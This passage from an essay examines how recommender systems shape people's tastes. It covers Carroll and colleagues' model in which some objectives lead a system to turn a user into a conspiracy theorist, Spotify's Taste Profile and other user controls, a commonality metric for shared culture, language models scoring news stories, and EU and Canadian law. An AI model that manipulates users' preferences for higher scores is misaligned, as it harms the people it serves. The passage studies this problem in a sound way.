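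Ashton and Franklin reject the penalty that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed in 2022, which penalizes a recommender for any shift in people's preferences away from a baseline. Even when causal analysis shows that a recommender changed someone, it can't show whether that person welcomed the change. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a service should learn people's meta-preferences and ask permission before it recommends something likely to change them. Film classification already works a little like this, since it tells people what a film contains before they watch it.

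But nobody can yet tell Clare what a year of jazz would do to her, so the service could not give her an accurate warning. It could more easily ask how she would like her taste to change, as Liang and Willemsen did when they let people pick a genre to explore. Her past would have shaped that answer too. Bourdieu, for example, would expect a person's wish to enjoy opera to depend much on social class.

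Ashton and Franklin themselves raise the worse problem that a system could change people's meta-preferences first and then respect them. Their best answer is that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, which should make this harder, but they don't know how much harder. The service could protect Clare by continuing to follow the wishes she expressed when she joined, but then at forty she would still be getting what she had wanted to want at twenty.

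### Whose preferences count

Carroll and Foote's team model this problem mathematically. A system takes a series of actions, each of which can change the person as well as her situation. She scores every action according to her state of mind, which includes her preferences, beliefs and mood. Because she would score the same action differently in different states, an instruction to maximise her total score is incomplete until somebody decides which state of mind's scores to use.

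In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob gives it 10 points for leaving him alone and −100 for showing him a theory. But seeing one theory turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives 100 points for theories and −100 for being left alone. If the system then leaves him alone, he goes back to normal. The table compares two plans over three steps.

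| Whose scores count | Leave Bob alone | Show him theories | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Shows theories |
| Bob's at the end | 30 | 300 | Shows theories |
| Bob's at the start | 30 | −300 | Leaves him alone |
| Both Bobs', and neither may lose | 30 and −300 | −300 and 300 | Leaves him alone |

The first rule is like that of a recommender trained by reinforcement learning, which adds up clicks as they come. It allows one bad reaction in exchange for two good ones. Carroll and colleagues compare the second rule to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people judge an answer after reading it. The second rule is even more permissive because it ignores the original Bob's preferences. A system following it would convert him even if it had only one step, since the converted Bob would give that step 100 points.

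Counting only the original Bob's scores protects him here because he met the system before he believed in conspiracies. If he had already been a conspiracy theorist when he signed up, the system would keep showing him theories permanently and would revive his interest if he lost it. The same rule can also push people away from where they started. The paper adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's great ambition is to be a poet although he would dislike the life. A system designed to fulfill his ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one long after he has come to hate the life.

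The fourth rule is one of the team's own proposals. It lets the system act only if every version of the person would score the result at least as highly as if the system had done nothing. Among the plans that pass, the system must not choose one if another would score higher with one version and no lower with any other. But when the two Bobs disagree this sharply, the only plan that passes is to do nothing.

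That may seem right for Bob. Carroll and colleagues then give the same numbers to Diana, who is lying on the couch, tired. An AI personal trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise. While tired, Diana gives a nudge −100. Once she has energy, she gives it 100 and says the trainer should nudge her even when she is too tired to want it. Many people who would protect Bob would want the trainer to get Diana moving, though others would call that paternalistic. A rule that looks only at the scores must treat the two cases alike, so it can't both stop the AI from converting Bob and let the trainer nudge Diana.

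The cautious rules would also forbid much ordinary education. Suppose a pupil scores each string quartet −1 at first, would score it 5 after a term of listening, and would score silence 0. A teacher following the fourth rule could never play the pupil a quartet, because she currently scores it below silence. Another of the team's proposals maximises scores at each moment but forbids any change in the person that would not have happened without the system. It would also stop the teacher, unless the pupil would have come to like quartets anyway.

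A defender of the first rule might propose changing Bob's scores, but this would protect him only over a short period. If Bob dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he could give the first theory −1,000, and over three steps the system would leave him alone. Over thirteen steps, the converted Bob's twelve scores of 100 would outweigh the −1,000, and the system would convert him. Bob could give the theory an even lower score to cover the longer period. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop. They also doubt that anyone can compare scores given by such different versions of a person.

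Bob and Diana probably differ in ways the scores leave out. Even on the couch, Diana may wish she were someone who exercised, while Bob has no wish to believe in conspiracies. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no direct way to express a preference about changing, and suggest adding one. That would include the meta-preferences that Ashton and Franklin recommend, but the system might learn to change those too.

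The paper compares eight objectives and finds that each either risks unwanted influence or forbids too much. Its conclusion is still cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help one another acceptably without settling whose preferences count. A good music teacher plays the quartet, watches how the pupil responds, and tries something else if she is miserable. Clare's service could try to do the same, but it can learn much less from a skipped track than a teacher can from a pupil's face.

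## What should a curating system aim at, and who should decide?

A streaming service may learn little from a skipped track, but it could ask listeners what they want to hear. It could also pursue aims that a public body sets for everybody, or let the company's managers choose. One app can combine all three, with a personal feed, a shared front page and a shelf that the marketing department fills. The disagreement is mostly over who should decide when the aims of listeners, the public body and managers conflict.

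### Asking the user

On 23 September 2026, after a trial in New Zealand, Spotify began offering its Taste Profile feature to American adults with paid accounts. It shows listeners a short written description of their tastes and lets them type in what they want to see more or less of on their home page. According to Hypebot's *Spotify Now Lets Listeners Tell Its Algorithm What They Want* (2026), changes usually appear within a few hours.

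Clare could therefore ask for jazz before she had ever played any, or ask for less of it because she meant to spend her evenings practising the piano. She can express a meta-preference this way, which she can't do through plays and skips. But her note is only a request, because Taste Profile doesn't accept rules such as "always show" or "never show". That makes it much weaker than the limits that people in Hunt Allcott's experiment set on their own phones.

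Prompted Playlist, an earlier feature, does something similar for a single playlist. A paying user describes "exactly" what she wants to hear, as Spotify puts it, and software compiles the playlist. Older controls let users exclude music from the data behind their recommendations. A parent can exclude a lullaby, for example, which Spotify says will reduce the song's influence but not remove it.

About 14 million of the first 100 million people who got Prompted Playlist were using it by the summer, according to Spotify (2026). That is a lot for a feature that requires typing, but the other 86 per cent were not using it, and Spotify's figure doesn't distinguish people who make a playlist every week from people who tried it once. Spotify also told investors that early signs on keeping subscribers were promising, but retention doesn't show whether subscribers hear different music.

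There is some evidence from elsewhere on whether such controls change what people see. *CLEAR* (2026) covers tools that let people state their interests in words, including on Instagram's short-video feed. One randomised test added a step to the existing filter that also pushed down items similar to the interests users had asked to see less of. Those interests then reappeared 12 per cent less often on the same day, and 24 per cent less often after four weeks, than with the filter alone. So the existing filter had been letting a fair amount through. For example, someone who asked for less boxing may still have been getting sparring clips that nobody had labelled as boxing.

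In *CTRL-Rec* (2025), 19 users of the film site Letterboxd tried a standard recommender and one that takes instructions in ordinary language. They found the second easier to control and were more satisfied with it. They had already seen 5 per cent of the films it recommended, compared with 15 per cent for the standard system. They marked 16 per cent of its films as interesting, against 14 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. With 19 people spending eight minutes on each system, the study could have missed even a fairly large effect, and it ended before anyone watched the films.

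Researchers still disagree about how well recommenders follow instructions. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear whether current systems can follow them, and focus on niche topics. Their motivating example is a person who wants to avoid films that would distress her. A system that mostly complies may not be good enough for her.

Many people also can't say what they want. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) argues that controls are useless to someone who senses that her feed is off but doesn't know which setting to change. Users who can choose may not choose variety. In *Beyond Centralization* (2026), people who could switch between rankings clicked more on standard recommendations than on a more diverse set. The paper concludes that diversity works best as an option. That seems reasonable, although clicks are a poor way to judge the diverse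 ranking, because someone who turns it on to broaden her taste has presumably accepted that she will like fewer of the results.

Asking a personal AI assistant to choose music may not give a user more control, because Spotify intends to keep making that choice. Yildirim (2026), in *Spotify Claims It Is 'Unusually Well-Positioned' for an Agentic AI Takeover*, reports that when someone asks an assistant for a running playlist, Spotify's own systems will handle the request and supply the music. The company's ranking would therefore still determine what the user hears.

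### A culture in common

Even perfect controls would serve each person separately. Public broadcasters such as the BBC have also aimed to give a whole population some culture in common while serving its minorities. In the late 1990s, for example, managers at BBC Radio 1 asked what justified a publicly funded pop station when there were so many commercial ones. They decided it should play new music before commercial stations would.

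Ferraro, Diaz and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content*, tried to turn the broadcasters' aim into a metric for recommender designers. Editors first choose categories of work they think everyone should get to know. Commonality then measures how familiar recommendations make the whole population with each category, and can be thought of as the probability that all users become familiar with it.

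Suppose a film service has four viewers and its editors have chosen African cinema. The table gives each viewer's chance of becoming familiar with African films under two recommenders. If the chances are independent, multiplying the four chances under a recommender gives the probability that all four viewers become familiar with African films.

| | Ann | Ben | Carla | Dev | Average | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
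| Personalised lists | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.002 |
| Partly shared lists | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.063 |

On average, the two recommenders give African films the same exposure. But the personalised one sends them to Ann and Ben, who already like them, and the other recommender makes it about 28 times more likely that all four viewers get to know them. Because the chances are multiplied, the same increase matters more for a viewer whose chance is low. Raising Ann's chance from 0.95 to 1 increases the product by about 5 per cent, while raising Carla's from 0.05 to 0.10 doubles it. With millions of viewers, the product would be close to zero under any recommender, so comparing logarithms would be easier.

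Showing everyone the same superhero film would not raise the commonality score, because superhero films are not in the chosen category. Commonality therefore differs from popularity, which recommenders already produce without being designed to. In their study of films, Ferraro and colleagues found that commonality captured something that the usual measures of accuracy, diversity, novelty and fairness did not. They concluded that services may need some features that aren't personalised. *Commonality in Recommender Systems* (Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to music and literature.

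Members of the team acknowledge that the measure doesn't capture whether people know they are sharing an experience, as readers of a Booker Prize winner do. An app could help its users know this by marking the films it is showing to everybody.

### Editors' criteria at scale

Besides choosing categories, editors judge individual works, which takes time. European public broadcasters share articles through A European Perspective, a news exchange that takes in about 2,000 stories a day. In *Public Service Algorithm*, Mel and Noir (2025) tested whether language models could score such stories by the editors' own standards.

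A committee of mostly senior editors had set four criteria: in-depth analysis, diversity (stories about under-reported communities), relevance across borders, and a forward-looking approach to common problems. Mel and Noir, who work for the European Broadcasting Union, picked 30 articles at random and recruited 30 editors to score them, and 27 of the editors took part. Eight language models scored the same articles, with a separate and much more detailed prompt for each criterion.

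The models could match the editors only as far as the editors agreed with one another. Mel and Noir measured how reliable the panel's average score was, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was 0.94 for in-depth analysis, 0.89 for cross-border relevance, 0.79 for diversity and 0.75 for forward-looking stories. Averaging hides a good deal of disagreement between individual editors. If ten editors had scored each article, a value of 0.75 for the panel would mean only about 0.23 for a single editor. One editor's diversity scores averaged 0.18, while another's averaged 3.2.

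Mel and Noir then compared each model's five best articles with the panel's. Qwen 72B and Mistral NeMo matched four of the panel's five, three other models matched three, and the last three matched two. Random selection would have matched fewer than one on average, so every model's choices reflected something of what the editors valued. The models did better on depth and cross-border relevance than on diversity, where they tended to give lower scores than the editors.

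This evidence is encouraging but weak. A difference of one article in a top five can move a model from the middle of the table to the top, and Mistral's larger model did worse than its small one, which suggests that luck played a part. The models date from 2024, and today's would probably do better. News is also an easier case than fiction, because it is easy to check whether an article quotes an expert, while few editors would try to explain in a page of instructions what makes a novel good.

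If a score like this works, a company could add it to its recommender's formula. But if the company gave it a weight near zero, it could cite the score in its annual report while its recommendations stayed almost the same.

### Who picks the categories

The main objection to the public-service proposal is that it restores the old gatekeeper. Whoever decides that everyone should know African cinema, rather than Korean cinema or heavy metal, has much the same power as the founders of Boston's museum, and can use software to apply it to millions of people.

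Categories also go wrong in unexpected ways. Canada has long required radio stations to play a minimum share of Canadian music, and its rules award points for who wrote and performed a song. In the early 1990s, the songs on an album by Bryan Adams, one of the country's biggest stars, failed to qualify as Canadian because he had written them with a foreign producer. The regulator later changed the rule.

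Two of the inventors of the commonality measure respond to the objection by proposing editors who draw on "value communities", the musicians, fans and critics who know a kind of music and argue about it. The editors would have to answer to these communities for their choices. The inventors reject the model in which a single expert sets the standard. They also deny that their proposal is elitist, since people develop their taste in popular and folk music just as they do in classical.

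This reply answers only part of the objection. Fans of a genre can tell an editor which of its records matter, but they can't settle how much room the genre deserves compared with others, and each community will presumably ask for more. The reply also leaves open who can dismiss an editor who ignores the fans. Still, the alternative would also use categories and weights. Spotify chose to keep AI Personas out of its playlists, and a listener who disagrees can't vote on that or appeal it. The rule in Adams's case was at least published, so people could quote it, mock it and get it changed.

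### What companies could change

Companies are unlikely to give up control of their rankings, but they could make two reforms on their own, both of which follow fairly directly from the models of Knight and others. One is to judge changes over months or years, because a short test can lead them to reject a style that people would have come to love. The other is deliberate exploration, or regularly recommending some works that the system doesn't expect to do well.

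A longer test does not have to delay a release, because a service can give nearly everyone the new recommender and keep a small group on the old one, as Netflix did for 60 days. The improvements Netflix tested raised viewing by 0.37 per cent. If it had kept one subscriber in twenty on the old recommender, total viewing would have been about 0.02 per cent lower. Even if the gap between the two groups grew sixfold over a year, the loss would be only about 0.1 per cent.

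The other drawbacks are harder to quantify. Engineers have to keep an old system running, and people in the held-back group get a slightly worse service without having chosen it. This kind of comparison also measures only the combined effect of a year's changes on people's taste. To measure one change's effect, the company would need a separate held-back group for it, and it makes far too many changes to do that for each.

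A service that recommends unfamiliar songs loses some plays. Suppose a listener plays 60 per cent of the familiar songs she is offered and 30 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. Giving one slot in twenty to unfamiliar songs lowers her overall rate to 58.5 per cent, a loss of one play in forty. Good guesses about which unfamiliar things people will like can reduce this loss. *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (2026) reports a 21-day randomised test that added suggestions from a language-model-based system to the usual ones. Streams of podcasts outside people's habits rose by 5.4 per cent, and such streams of shows that were new to them rose by 14.3 per cent, with no fall in overall engagement. But the system recommended shows it predicted people would like, and three weeks is too short to show whether anyone acquired a taste.

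A company also can't keep all the benefit of exploring. If Spotify spends a year getting Clare to love jazz, she can switch to Apple Music, which then benefits from her new taste. Spotify found that people with varied listening are less likely to leave, but it doesn't know whether making someone's listening more varied would make her stay. So companies will probably explore less than would be good for listeners as a whole.

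A company's interests also don't always match its users'. On the same call where they praised Prompted Playlist, Spotify's managers said they were carefully increasing "friction" in the free service in some emerging markets so that more people would pay. This is ordinary business, and subscriptions pay for the music, but it is also a reason not to let the people who run the service decide its aims alone.

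### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, regulates disclosure and user choice more than what recommenders aim at. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language in their terms and conditions, including the criteria that matter most and the reasons for their relative importance. A platform that offers several rankings must let users switch between them easily. The Act exempts small companies from these duties. It doesn't require any platform to publish the weights, so a platform can disclose that shares count for more than likes without disclosing how much more.

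Article 38 adds a duty for very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Amazon's store. For each recommender, they must offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling. In EU law, profiling means using personal data to assess things like a person's interests or behaviour.

An option without profiling isn't necessarily a good one. A list of the most popular videos would satisfy Article 38, but by Netflix's estimates it would concentrate viewing on fewer titles. Around the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. Those users spent less time on the apps but saw more posts from untrustworthy sources. The experiment concerned politics, and no experiment as good exists for music or books.

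How a company presents the option matters too. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta in a case brought by Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling but kept returning people to the profiled one. The court ordered Meta to keep users' chosen feed in place.

The Act's rules for platforms cover services that publish what their users supply, so they mostly don't apply to Netflix, which licenses its catalogue. Netflix falls under a different EU law, the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which does set an aim. At least 30 per cent of an on-demand catalogue must be European, and the service must give those works prominence. The directive lets national governments decide what counts as prominence.

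Canada goes further towards telling services what to recommend. Under the Broadcasting Act, as amended by the Online Streaming Act of 2023, online services should clearly promote and recommend Canadian programming in English, French and Indigenous languages, and make it possible to discover. The broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, can set binding conditions on discoverability, meaning how easily people come across Canadian works. But it may not require a specific algorithm or source code, so companies choose how to meet those conditions. The CRTC held hearings in September 2025 on how to apply the new rules to music services.

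Quebec passed its own law in December 2025. It amends the province's charter of rights to include a right to discover and access original French-language works, and lets the government set by regulation how much of this work digital services must offer. It is too early for good evidence of how either law has affected what people listen to. Quotas worked well on radio partly because listeners heard whatever the station played, but a streaming listener can skip every French song on her home page.

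Much will depend on what the regulators count. A service could meet a target of 20 per cent French-language plays if a fifth of its listeners played only French songs and the rest played none. Measuring commonality would reveal this, because the score depends most on the listeners who hear the least French music. Researchers could also compare French speakers in Quebec with those in New Brunswick before and after the provincial rules take effect. The streaming services would have to provide the data, either at the researchers' request or because regulators required it.
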